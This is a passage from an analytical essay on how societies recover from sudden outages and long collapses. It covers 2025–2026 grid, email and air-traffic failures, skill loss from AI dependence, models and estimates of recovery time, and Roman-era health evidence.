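At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Voltage on the grid had risen too high, so power plants disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage even higher. The final stage took seconds. Trains stopped between stations, many shops could take only cash, and several people died, including a family in Galicia poisoned by fumes from a generator. Operators restored the Portuguese grid around midnight and the Spanish grid by about four in the morning.

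Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, governments and schools, was disrupted for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft needed another twelve hours to deal with the backlog and declare the incident resolved. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that the failure left 450 million users without email, and KIRO 7's *Microsoft blames months-old software glitch for global service outage* (2026) reports that it reached 70 countries. Some customers got their email back sooner, including Redmond, who was without it for nearly 18 hours (*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, 2026).

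Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Three ordinary events exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the meeting program Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. The company says its servers could normally have handled all three at once.

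The next day, a contractor's newly installed router in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted air traffic control across the United States. Funk and Freking (2026), in *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop*, report that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This overloaded the 25-year-old routers elsewhere, and radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide. The stop lasted more than four hours according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026), and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

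Deutscher counts more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Richardson (2026) gives nearly 20,000 in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, probably because the counts cover different numbers of days. Officials announced on Saturday that air traffic operations had fully resumed, but airlines still cancelled thousands of flights that day (Miller and Williams, 2026, *FAA ground stop aftermath cancels thousands of Saturday flights*). On Sunday, the disruption was expected to last into Monday (Duster, 2026, *Flight disruptions expected to last into Monday*).

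| Failure | Reach | Length of the fault or stoppage | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers worldwide | Faulty file available for 78 minutes | Six days for about 97% of machines |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | More than 50 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Some trains still disrupted the next day |
| Exchange Online, November 2026 | 450 million users | 23 hours 50 minutes | About 36 hours, including the backlog |
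| US air traffic control, November 2026 | 17 of 22 regional centres | Four to five hours | About three days |

These failures are useful evidence because AI services run on the same kinds of networks, software and power supplies. None was a failure of AI systems, and Microsoft denied that AI agents had caused its outage.

### AI and the pressure to patch

American officials soon ruled out an attack as the cause of the November outages. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed them to software patching. He said AI can scan software for security flaws much faster than before, so organisations have more flaws to patch, and faults occur when they take systems down and bring them back up. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee,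 agreed, saying that companies and agencies were under pressure to fix many flaws at once in systems whose builders had not planned for so much change.

This explanation fits the general trend better than it fits the two largest failures. The FAA's contractor was replacing old copper lines with fibre, not closing a newly found security hole. Microsoft's defect did come from an earlier fix, but that does not show that AI had found the original problem. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages "completely unrelated". He and Clayton could both be right, since outages with separate causes may still become more common when everyone is changing their systems at once. Clayton expects more outages, according to *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026).

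Faster discovery of flaws leaves less time to adapt safely. A company that tests a patch for a month stays exposed to attackers during that time, but installing the patch immediately risks causing an outage. Releasing updates in stages reduces the risk of an outage without a long delay. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all its customers at the same time, but it now releases such updates to small groups first, so a bad one should disable far fewer machines.

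### Speed relative to adaptation

To estimate how long people would go without a service, let D be the length of the outage, S the substitution time and B the buffer, all in days. The shortage lasts from the day the buffer runs out until either the original service returns or the substitute starts working, whichever comes sooner:

unmet need = min(D, S) − B,

or zero if the result is negative. With a 30-day outage, a 10-day substitution time and a 3-day buffer, the unmet need is 10 − 3 = 7 days. The table changes one term at a time.

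| Outage (days) | Substitution time (days) | Buffer (days) | Unmet need (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 90 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 3 | 27 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Once a substitute is working, it no longer matters whether the outage lasts one month or three. Each extra day of buffer removes a day of unmet need, until none remains. Faster substitution helps only if the substitute is ready before the service returns, which is why few customers build an alternative to a service that fails for an hour.

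The formula assumes that people notice the failure and start work on a substitute at once, but they may not notice a hidden flaw right away. If staff take 14 days to discover that an AI system has been making bad decisions, the substitute is ready on day 24 instead of day 10, and the unmet need rises from 7 days to 21. The formula also treats a function as either working or stopped, although many would continue at half capacity. And if a second outage comes before anyone has refilled the stocks, the buffer is zero.

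D has to measure how long people go without the function they need, not how long the machine that provides it is down. The ground stop lasted about five hours, but for a traveller who could not fly until Monday, the outage lasted three days.

The same reasoning explains why slow collapses were often easier to live through. Suppose a region loses its outside supplies evenly over 70 years and needs one year to replace each part locally. At any moment, only the part lost in the past year is missing, about 1.4 per cent of the total. If all the supplies stopped on one day, the region would have none of them for a year. The total loss is one year's worth of supplies either way, but people can live with 1.4 per cent less for decades and may not survive a year without any outside supplies.

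In practice, the sudden loss would be worse than this, because everyone would need the same replacements at the same time. A region with just enough toolmakers to replace a seventieth of its tools each year could not replace them all in one.

### Why fast failures have ended quickly

A natural objection is that fast failures should worry us less than slow ones, because so far they have been repaired fast. All four failures in the table were largely over within a week. By Davies's distinction, they were emergencies, sudden events of the kind that institutions exist to handle, rather than crises, which threaten to break the institutions themselves.

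This pattern exists because a sudden technical fault often follows a recent change, which engineers can undo. The FAA turned off the new router, and Moon (2026), in *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, reports that it also disabled the 68 others already installed. It then went back to the old ones. Nobody could undo the fall of the western Roman government in this way, because that government had lost its provinces, taxes and soldiers over seventy years for many reasons.

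However, quick repair depended on conditions that a worse failure might remove. The FAA still had its old routers, which it had been planning to replace. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids using power from France, Morocco and their own plants. In both cases, as in the AI outages of September 2026, most of the equipment was undamaged, and the people who understood it could reach it.

### What could make a fast failure last

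A failure sometimes also disables the tools engineers need to fix it. After the CrowdStrike update, many technicians needed recovery keys to unlock computers' encrypted disks, but some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres from the internet. This disabled the internal tools engineers would have used to correct the fault, so they had to go to the data centres in person. The company's services were down for about six hours. The Exchange Online outage also affected Intune, which many IT departments use to manage their staff's computers.

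AI could create more of these loops. Programmers who rely on an AI assistant to find faults would lose it in an AI outage, as users of Claude Code briefly did in September 2026. They could still find faults in code they understood, but more slowly, and some of the code might be unfamiliar because AI had written it.

A system may also be hard to restart even after engineers have found the fault. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators begin with the few that can start without outside power, usually hydroelectric plants, and reconnect the grid section by section, matching supply to demand at each step. They need telephones or radios to coordinate this, but many mobile phone masts have batteries for only a few hours, and the restart slows further if it outlasts them.

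At Microsoft, servers that came back into service were immediately overloaded by waiting requests and stopped responding again, as a company executive explained in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

Even without a second failure, a backlog can take much longer to clear than the outage that caused it. If a service normally uses a share u of its capacity and all the missed work waits for it, then

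time to clear the backlog = D × u / (1 − u).

A service that normally uses half its capacity can clear a one-day backlog in one day. At 80 per cent it takes four days, and at 95 per cent it takes 19. If planes usually fly 80 per cent full, for example, the passengers from one lost day need the empty seats of the next four. Some people give up and stay at home, which shortens the queue, but patients waiting for treatment cannot do that safely. Companies that use AI to run closer to full capacity would save money in normal times but recover more slowly from a disruption.

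Damaged equipment or data would slow a repair most. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that recorded who could use its network. One copy of those records survived in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the server there. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in only ten days, but it had working suppliers and, by luck, an undamaged copy of the records.

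A physical loss could take far longer to repair. Large transformers take one to two years to make, and a data centre cannot run without power. An outage that long would almost always exceed the substitution time. How much people suffered would then depend on how quickly they could manage without AI, because they could not wait for the repair.

### The slow loss of human ability

The gradual loss of human skills resembles premodern decline more than the other kinds of breakdown do. It has no clear starting date, and each step makes sense to the person who takes it. A hospital that does not replace a retiring specialist saves a salary, just as a Roman landowner who stopped repairing a villa saved the cost of builders. People who join later see the lower level of skill as normal, so nobody may notice how much has been lost.

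Lessons about gradual decline are therefore a better guide here than lessons about sudden shocks. Advice drawn from shocks, such as storing more supplies, adds a few days to B but does not stop S from growing each year. If staff departures raise S, the substitution time, from 10 days to 30, the unmet need in the worked example rises from 7 days to 27, even though the outage does not last any longer.

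As Roman trade shrank, people felt the loss and began to make things for themselves. A firm that is losing its human skills is under no such pressure while its AI service continues. The skills disappear gradually, but the firm could feel the effects all at once if that service stopped.

Davies describes a medieval crisis that fits this combination better than the fall of Rome does. Europe's population had been outgrowing its farmland for decades before the Great Famine of 1315–1317, so little spare food was left when an unusually cold and wet year came. The weather was less extreme than after the volcanic eruption of AD 536, and Davies argues that it did so much damage because the margin had already gone. An ordinary AI outage could do similar damage to an organisation that had spent twenty years losing the people who could work without AI.

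Skills may also fade much faster than that. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, and the clinics became busier, so AI may not account for the whole fall. If AI caused much of it, experienced staff could lose some of their ability within months, long before they retire.

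## Comparing recovery: what survivors would have to rebuild from

A breakdown could leave people without AI but with working power stations, factories and farms, or it could destroy industry as well. Discussions of recovery often fail to distinguish these two losses. In the first case, people would have to restart the AI or relearn older methods. In the second, they would have to rebuild the means of making almost everything they use. Recovery estimates that run to thousands of years apply only to this second case.

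Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any assessment of recovery must specify which functions matter and how much of each would count as restored. The recovered society need not have the same institutions or technology as the old one. They also distinguish a long loss from a permanent one. A collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable, so anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise.

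### Going back to life before AI

In 2015 banks cleared payments, supermarkets ordered food and engineers balanced power grids with far less AI than they use now. Many of the people who did that work are still alive, and their methods are written down. It seems to follow that losing AI would return the world to something like 2015, when most countries were richer and better fed than at almost any earlier time.

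Survivors of an AI breakdown would not have to reinvent anything. A bank that lost its fraud model, for example, could look up how it used to catch fraud. But going back to the methods of 2015 would require the equipment and staff of 2015, and less of both remains with each year of AI use.

Retired systems are the most visible obstacle. A firm that has scrapped its old software may have no computer that can run it, and its records may have changed format since. Staffing is another obstacle, because the workload has often grown. Suppose a bank once employed 100 people to review suspicious payments. Payments have since tripled, and the bank has kept 20 reviewers to supervise an AI system. Going back to human review would take 300 people, 15 times the present staff, while other banks were trying to hire them too.

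The remaining staff may also be out of practice. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this "capability debris", one of several kinds of damage that remain after an organisation removes an AI system. Another is "procedural debris", routines designed around the system that people keep following after it is gone. Frimpong's two main examples offer little evidence about lost skills. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that marked down women's applications, but nobody outside the company has established how the tool affected its recruiters afterwards. The Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection system helped produce false accusations against about 26,000 families. This well-documented case shows that switching a system off does not undo the harm, but the harm was debt and broken families rather than any loss of skill among officials.

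Better evidence comes from *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), a study of a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, a program had handled the accounting for the company's fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked this function, so accountants had to work out by hand, usually in a spreadsheet, how much value each asset had lost. They had forgotten parts of the procedure and expected to make mistakes. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, Rinta-Kahila later said that the accountants had been unable to complete the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients.

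The study covers one company and 16 interviewees, and the software followed fixed rules, so it was not AI in the sense used here. The study still shows that qualified people can lose a skill without noticing while the software works. The accountants had advantages that a wider failure might remove. The software's maker was still in business and sold advice on the same procedures, and the company's other systems worked normally.

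Few organisations know how they would cope if their AI systems failed. Shelby observes that in financial firms, one group of staff usually checks whether an AI system is fair and accurate while another plans for disruptions, and the two rarely share a list of systems. A model can therefore pass every check even though no one has asked how the service would run without it.

If industry survived, people could also rebuild the AI. Much of the research behind it is public, copies of many models exist in several countries, and programmers trained the first large language models without help from AI. Rebuilding would be slow if a shared flaw had made people distrust every existing model, or if a government had banned them. But it would probably take months or a few years, and until then people would only have to perform the most urgent functions without AI.

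### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a mathematical model. In *The enrichment paradox*, they argue that better AI can make people so dependent that their skills collapse, and that a society that had delegated its work for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

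The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human ability at a task, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. They change over time as follows:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The first part of the top equation describes learning. People learn at rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some ability. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no ability learn slowly through education. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at rate β and increases with delegation. In the bottom equation, K is the AI's ability. Delegation grows when the AI is better than people (K − H), and social pressure, δ, adds to it.

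These equations have two stable outcomes when K is below 1. People either keep full ability and delegate nothing, or lose all ability and delegate everything. Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, and repeated the simulation 50 times at each level of K.

| Ability of the AI (K) | Average human ability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
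| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The steepest fall comes at about K = 0.85, which they treat as the critical threshold. To compare real systems with this threshold, they divided an AI model's scores on four tests, including medical and law exams, by the scores of human experts. GPT-4's ratio averaged 0.86 in March 2023, so by this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. They accept that test scores probably overstate how well AI does real work.

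In the simulations, people ended with more ability when they had to practice. With K at 0.90, human ability ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed, and at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable in a quarter of the time steps and people had to do the work themselves. In a separate test, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their ability from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still below 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient.

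### Where the centuries come from

The claim about centuries depends on how fast people can relearn something from nothing. The paper's supplement states that, with all AI removed, climbing from zero to half of full ability takes about 2,000 time units. This seems to assume that learning stays at its very slow starting rate. In the model, though, learning speeds up as people gain ability. Solving the top equation with D = 0 and the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives

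ln(102) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 time units.

This is fairly close to the 78 units that the main text gives for recovery with the same ε.

Park and colleagues never fix the length of a time unit, so 92 units could be many different lengths of time. They estimated forgetting per lesson for students, per week for doctors and per month for pilots. Ninety-two weeks is less than two years, and 92 months is less than eight years. Ninety-two units would span even two centuries only if each lasted more than two years.

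One of their estimates does imply a recovery lasting centuries. They fitted the learning rate to school mathematics scores from 15 countries and got α = 0.013. If the unit is a year, as seems likely from the data, climbing from zero would take about 350 years. But children start with almost no mathematics, and most learn a useful amount within ten years of school. The fitted rate describes small changes in national averages, so it is a poor guide to how fast beginners learn.

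Children learn this quickly because they have teachers and books, which the model represents only through ε. When Park and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell from 78 units to 28. The long recovery times therefore come largely from assuming that a society without AI would also have almost nobody to teach the lost skill.

Ten years of delegation would not erase every skill either. If people delegate everything, the fraction of a skill they keep after time t is e^(−βt), where β is the forgetting rate. At the rate estimated for pilots, 0.002 a month, they would keep 79 per cent after ten years. At the rate for finding one's way without satellite navigation, 0.01 a month, they would keep 30 per cent. The rate taken from the Polish colonoscopy study, 0.02 a week, would leave almost nothing, but only if a decline measured over three months continued unchanged for ten years.

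Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Each forgetting rate comes from a single measurement. The model gives a good reason to keep some people in practice, but it does not show that an industrial society would need centuries to learn to manage without AI.

A more realistic danger is that the last experts leave before anyone records what they know. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Making the material again took several years and tens of millions of dollars. Several years is a long time to go without a working water supply or hospital, though it is far less than centuries. The programme also had only one skill to recover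 and could draw on the rest of American industry.

### Estimates for rebuilding industry

If industry itself collapsed, the estimates become much longer and less certain. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, starts from the worst case, in which survivors live by hunting and gathering, and adds up the time that three historical changes typically took:

- about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to settled farming, based on changes in ancient population and on the spread of farming in the Near East
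- about 2,500 years from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, based on the growth of complexity in 23 regions
- about 500 years from there to modern industry, based on the falling share of workers in farming since 1300

Jehn's total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 given the uncertainty in each step. He notes that no actual society went through all three steps at this typical pace, and he assumes a climate suitable for farming. The total is how long recovery would take if it happened, and he is unsure whether the last step would happen again.

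Recovery time would depend heavily on what survivors started with. If they could still farm, they could skip Jehn's first step, leaving about 3,000 years. If they also kept working states, only the last 500 of those years would remain.

Luisa Rodriguez, in a draft written in 2019 and 2020, also imagines a return to hunting and gathering, but she expects farming to resume within years. She starts with a best guess of 10,000 years from the start of farming to the conditions for an industrial revolution, then estimates how much faster or slower progress would be the second time.

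| What would be different the second time | Guessed effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer accessible natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these numbers gives her best-case range of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic range, 1,000 to 33,000 years, assumes that the first industrial revolution came unusually early by luck.

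Rodriguez attributes most of the speed-up to institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, but calls this guess very speculative. If they made no difference, the same calculation would give about 1,100 to 18,400 years. She posted the draft more than two years after writing it, with a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for a very long time.

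Before her adjustments, Rodriguez allows 10,000 years from early farming to industry, while Jehn allows only 3,000. He adds up the periods in which societies were developing, whereas her figure covers nearly the whole time between the first farms and the first steam-powered factories, including long periods with little change. Her final total is lower than his because she then shortens it to account for what survivors would inherit. Applying her multipliers to Jehn's 5,000 years would reduce it to between 56 and 1,800 years.

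Haydn Belfield considers a collapse with no recovery unlikely but says nobody can rule it out. He does not estimate how many years recovery would take. He gave this view in a comment on a video script by A Happier World, which makes films about humanity's long-term future. The comment summarized his chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse*, a 2023 collection edited by Miguel Centeno and colleagues.

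Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) use much shorter recovery times in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, which simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. A collapsed civilisation becomes active again after 0 to 100 years. They chose these delays to fit each scenario and state that the values do not come from observation. Becoming active again also means only that growth restarts, often from a much lower level of technology. The simulation therefore gives no evidence that recovery would be quick. It is more useful for showing that outcomes depended most on how fast a civilisation used up its resources and how much of them it got back after a collapse.

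None of these figures describes an AI breakdown. Jehn and Rodriguez start from a world without farms or factories, and Rodriguez considers catastrophes that kill at least nine people in ten. Even if an AI failure stopped electricity for a year and caused a terrible famine, most buildings and machines would remain, along with many people who knew how to use them. Recovery should take far less time than either estimate, unless the survivors failed to restart industry before those people died.

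### Knowledge, metal and seed

Survivors of an industrial collapse would have far more copies of their knowledge than any earlier society had. Only a few palace scribes knew the script that Mycenaean Greece lost. The world now has about 2.6 million libraries, by Rodriguez's count. Some 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in dry regions. Some of the most useful knowledge is also simple. People who know that germs cause disease can boil water and wash their hands, and they can treat severe diarrhoea with clean water, sugar and salt.

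However, examples and instructions do not always preserve a skill. Europeans largely stopped making concrete after the Roman period, and Rodriguez dates its return to 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome stood throughout. Much practical skill never gets written down, so a manual could explain how a chip factory works without enabling anyone to run one. Small groups lose such skill more easily because they have fewer teachers and fewer pupils who surpass them.

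Survivors would find metal more easily than the first miners did, because cities contain huge amounts of it in refined form. They could melt down steel beams and copper wire instead of mining ore. Some salvaged objects, such as precise metal screws, would save much more time than others. These screws took two or three centuries to develop, and machine tools depend on them. One good screw from an old workshop can guide the cutting of many more.

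Survivors would also have better crops. Most modern wheat and rice plants pollinate themselves, so their saved seed grows into much the same plant the next year, unlike seed from the hybrid maize described earlier. Short-stemmed varieties put more of their growth into grain, though they need plenty of fertiliser to give their highest yields. European survivors could plant potatoes and maize, which no Roman farmer had.

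AI models that run without the internet would give survivors a new kind of help. A small open-weight model can run on an ordinary laptop powered by a solar panel. It could explain a textbook, translate a foreign manual or suggest why a pump had stopped. It would also make mistakes, and isolated people would have few ways to check advice that could be dangerous if wrong, such as a drug dose. It would be most valuable in the first years, when people could use it alongside books and write down whatever proved correct.

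### Fuel, chip factories and outside help

Fuel could be harder to obtain than in the first industrial revolution because miners have already taken much of the coal nearest the surface. A Happier World's summary of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill describes a catastrophe with 80 million survivors, who would struggle to rebuild industry if coal were hard to reach. Rodriguez is more hopeful. She points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine, an open pit in the United States that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850, when its industrial revolution was well under way.

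Both could be right, depending on where the survivors live. The mine is in Wyoming, far from the sea, and would be no use to people in Europe until somebody had restored railways and ships. It also relies on enormous machines, so people with picks and carts would get much less from it.

Charcoal is a partial substitute for coal, and Brazil still makes some of its iron with it, but producing it takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields four tonnes of dry wood a year, enough for one tonne of charcoal, replacing Britain's 50 million tons of coal in 1850 would take about 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. A smaller population would need less, and water and wind could supply some of the power. A second industrial revolution looks possible without cheap coal, but it would probably be slower and more limited to places with forests or fast rivers.

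Chip factories would be among the last things to return. The most advanced ones rely on machines that print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each has more than 100,000 parts. A new factory takes several years to build even when all its suppliers are working. Survivors could start with simpler chips like those of the 1970s, which could control machinery but not run a large AI model.

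Survivors might also have no outside society to learn from. By Jehn's figures, China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, largely because it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn therefore uses 500 years for survivors who could not. Books and ruins would replace some of that help, but survivors would have no one to sell them machines or train their engineers.

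### How long computers would last

Existing computers would keep working for some time after the factories closed. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in AI chips or their memory had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a system of 16,384 chips. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would have such a fault each year. If every fault destroyed a chip and nobody could replace it, half would be gone in a little over seven years.

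This figure is pessimistic, because some faults were repairable and the chips were under extremely heavy load. At a loss of 3 per cent a year, half the chips would still work after about 23 years. Chips in dry storage should last longer, and survivors could repair machines with parts from broken ones. The computers on the two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, ran for more than 45 years, though they are far simpler than an AI chip. On Earth, fans, power supplies and batteries would often fail before the chips did.

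| Equipment or record | Rough lifetime without replacement |
|---|---|
| AI chips in heavy use | Half lost in about 7 to 23 years |
| Hard disks in use | Often 5 to 10 years |
| Solid-state drives without power | Perhaps only a year for a worn drive in a warm room; often several years for a new one |
| Magnetic tape | Up to about 30 years if cool and dry, but it needs a working tape drive |
| Solar panels | 25 years or more, with slowly falling output |
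| Books in a dry climate | Centuries |

People could preserve data by copying it from one drive to another, but only while some drives still worked. Offline AI would therefore be available in useful amounts for perhaps one or two decades, long enough to help a country restart its power stations and factories. If rebuilding took centuries, only what people had put on paper or taught to their children would survive.

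### Does civilisation always come back?

History supports this lesson well for farming and for states. Both arose separately in several parts of the world, including China and the Americas, and new states usually appeared where old ones had fallen. Populations recover too. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered in about two hundred years.

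History offers almost no evidence about whether survivors could rebuild industry, because no industrial world has ever collapsed. The industrial revolution happened once, in Britain, and spread from there. Some historians think that Rome or Song dynasty China came close to having one. China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, but its growth stalled after the dynasty fell. Historians still disagree about whether these societies were unlucky or lacked something essential.

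The quickest recoveries also happened inside a larger society that was still working. In Hiroshima, some trains and water pumps were running again within days of the atomic bomb in 1945, and the population returned to its previous level within ten years. The rest of Japan could send supplies and workers. The city of Rome, which lost the empire that had fed it, did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

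Recovery is likely but not certain. A society that lost only AI would very probably recover within years, because it would still have its factories, books and teachers. After a worldwide loss of industry, farming states would likely return wherever the climate allowed. Industry would more likely than not return too, given what survivors would inherit, but that could take anywhere from a few generations to several thousand years.

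Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. A recovered society can be very different from the one before it, as in Greece, where the palace kings never returned and independent city-states took their place.

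## Lessons that mislead

A lesson can describe past collapses accurately and still be bad advice for a city that depends on AI. Earlier sections cast doubt on the common beliefs that decline leaves time to adapt and that civilisation always returns. Three other popular lessons are that collapse often relieves ordinary people, that civilisations have a typical lifespan, and that a strained society can save itself by simplifying. Each has some historical support but depends on conditions that modern cities mostly do not meet.

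### Freedom from the tax collector

The argument that collapse helps ordinary people begins with how ancient states treated them. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that early states had to keep much of their population by force. In the Aeon essay cited earlier, the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp applies this to Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq. He argues that when the Sumerian state fell around 2000 BC, peasants escaped long hours in the fields, heavy taxes, slavery and disease.

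His evidence for this is indirect: the skeletons of hunter-gatherers suggest a more varied diet and an easier life than farmers had. But most people in the region went on farming after the state fell, so the comparison shows how farming harmed them without showing what they gained from the collapse.

Tainter gives an economic reason why collapse might bring some relief. Societies add officials, soldiers and rules to solve problems. The first additions usually bring large benefits, but later ones tend to cost more and achieve less. In his account of the late Roman Empire, taxes rose to pay for a bigger army and administration that made farmers no safer, and some farmers abandoned their land. If people pay more for a layer of government than they get from it, losing that layer can leave them better off.

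Kemp makes the broadest version of the claim in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). "Goliath" is his name for a society in which a few people dominate the rest, ultimately by force. According to a review in The Tyee (2025), he holds that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell, and that some collapses were almost tranquil. Wismayer's profile of Kemp, in *Humanity's Endgame*, cites his figure that by the end of the western empire, people were 8 cm shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued.

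However, the 8 cm fall is the difference between the heights of real skeletons and a projection that assumes people would have kept growing taller for centuries if Rome had not conquered them. Nobody has measured such a fall, and excavation cannot test the assumption behind it.

### Health after Rome

The largest collection of evidence, in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), contains more than 35,000 bone measurements from over 10,000 adults who were born between 500 BC and AD 750 and lived in Roman territory. Few of the skeletons are complete, and the usual formulas for estimating height from a single bone fit Roman bodies badly, so the researchers combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into one score. The score shows whether people were getting bigger or smaller, but it cannot be converted into centimetres.

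The score fell during the last two centuries BC and was lowest in the late first century AD, when Rome was near the height of its power. It then rose slowly until the fifth century, when it began to rise much faster. This supports Kemp's claim that people were taller after the western government fell. But the recovery began about three centuries before the fall, so the fall cannot explain the whole recovery.

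Other measures of living standards moved in the opposite direction. In Egypt, family incomes rose from about two to about four times subsistence level in the century and a half before a plague in AD 165, then declined. Houses were better at the empire's peak than later. Animal bones and plant remains show that people also ate more meat and a wider range of fruit and vegetables at the peak, which contradicts the claim that they ate better after the empire fell.

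Jongman and colleagues think disease most likely explains why people who ate well grew less. Roman cities were crowded and dirty, and ships and roads carried infections between them. Children who are often ill grow less, even on a good diet. As cities shrank and trade declined, infections would have spread less easily. If this is right, people grew taller mainly because fewer of them lived close together, and lower taxes may have had little effect.

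Burial customs could also have distorted the results. Until the first century AD many Romans cremated their dead, and richer families may have done so more often. If rich people were also taller, the surviving skeletons would be shorter on average than the population was. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend. ACOUP takes the problem more seriously, because rich people probably ate more meat than peasants in every premodern period.

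Smaller studies suggest that height depended heavily on where people lived. For *Height and Health in Roman and Post-Roman Gaul, a Life Course Approach*, Quade and Gowland examined 844 skeletons from 13 sites. Men's thigh bones averaged 44.6 cm in the south in both the Roman and post-Roman periods, but 46.4 cm in the post-Roman north, a difference of roughly 4 cm in height. The Roman skeletons all came from two towns, and only 14 of the Roman men had a measurable thigh bone. Quade and Gowland also had too few Roman skeletons from the north to compare the two periods there. The northern men may have been taller because of their region or because most of them lived in the countryside.

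The same skeletons give mixed evidence on health. Defects in tooth enamel, a sign of illness or hunger in childhood, affected 22 per cent of people in the Roman towns, compared with 8 per cent in the post-Roman south and 14 per cent in the north. But porous bone in the eye sockets, which can result from anaemia or a poor diet, became more common.

The difference between town and country is clearer in England. *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on England* (Pitt 2025) compared the Iron Age and Roman skeletons of 274 women and 372 children under three and a half.

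| Group | Women with signs of poor health | Children with signs of poor health | Children with stunted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Age | 62% | 26% | 3% |
| Roman countryside | 64% | 41% | 25% |
| Roman towns | 81% | 62% | 52% |

Roman rule did the most harm in towns, although rural children also suffered. These figures show what happened when Rome arrived in England, so they are only indirect evidence of what happened when it left.

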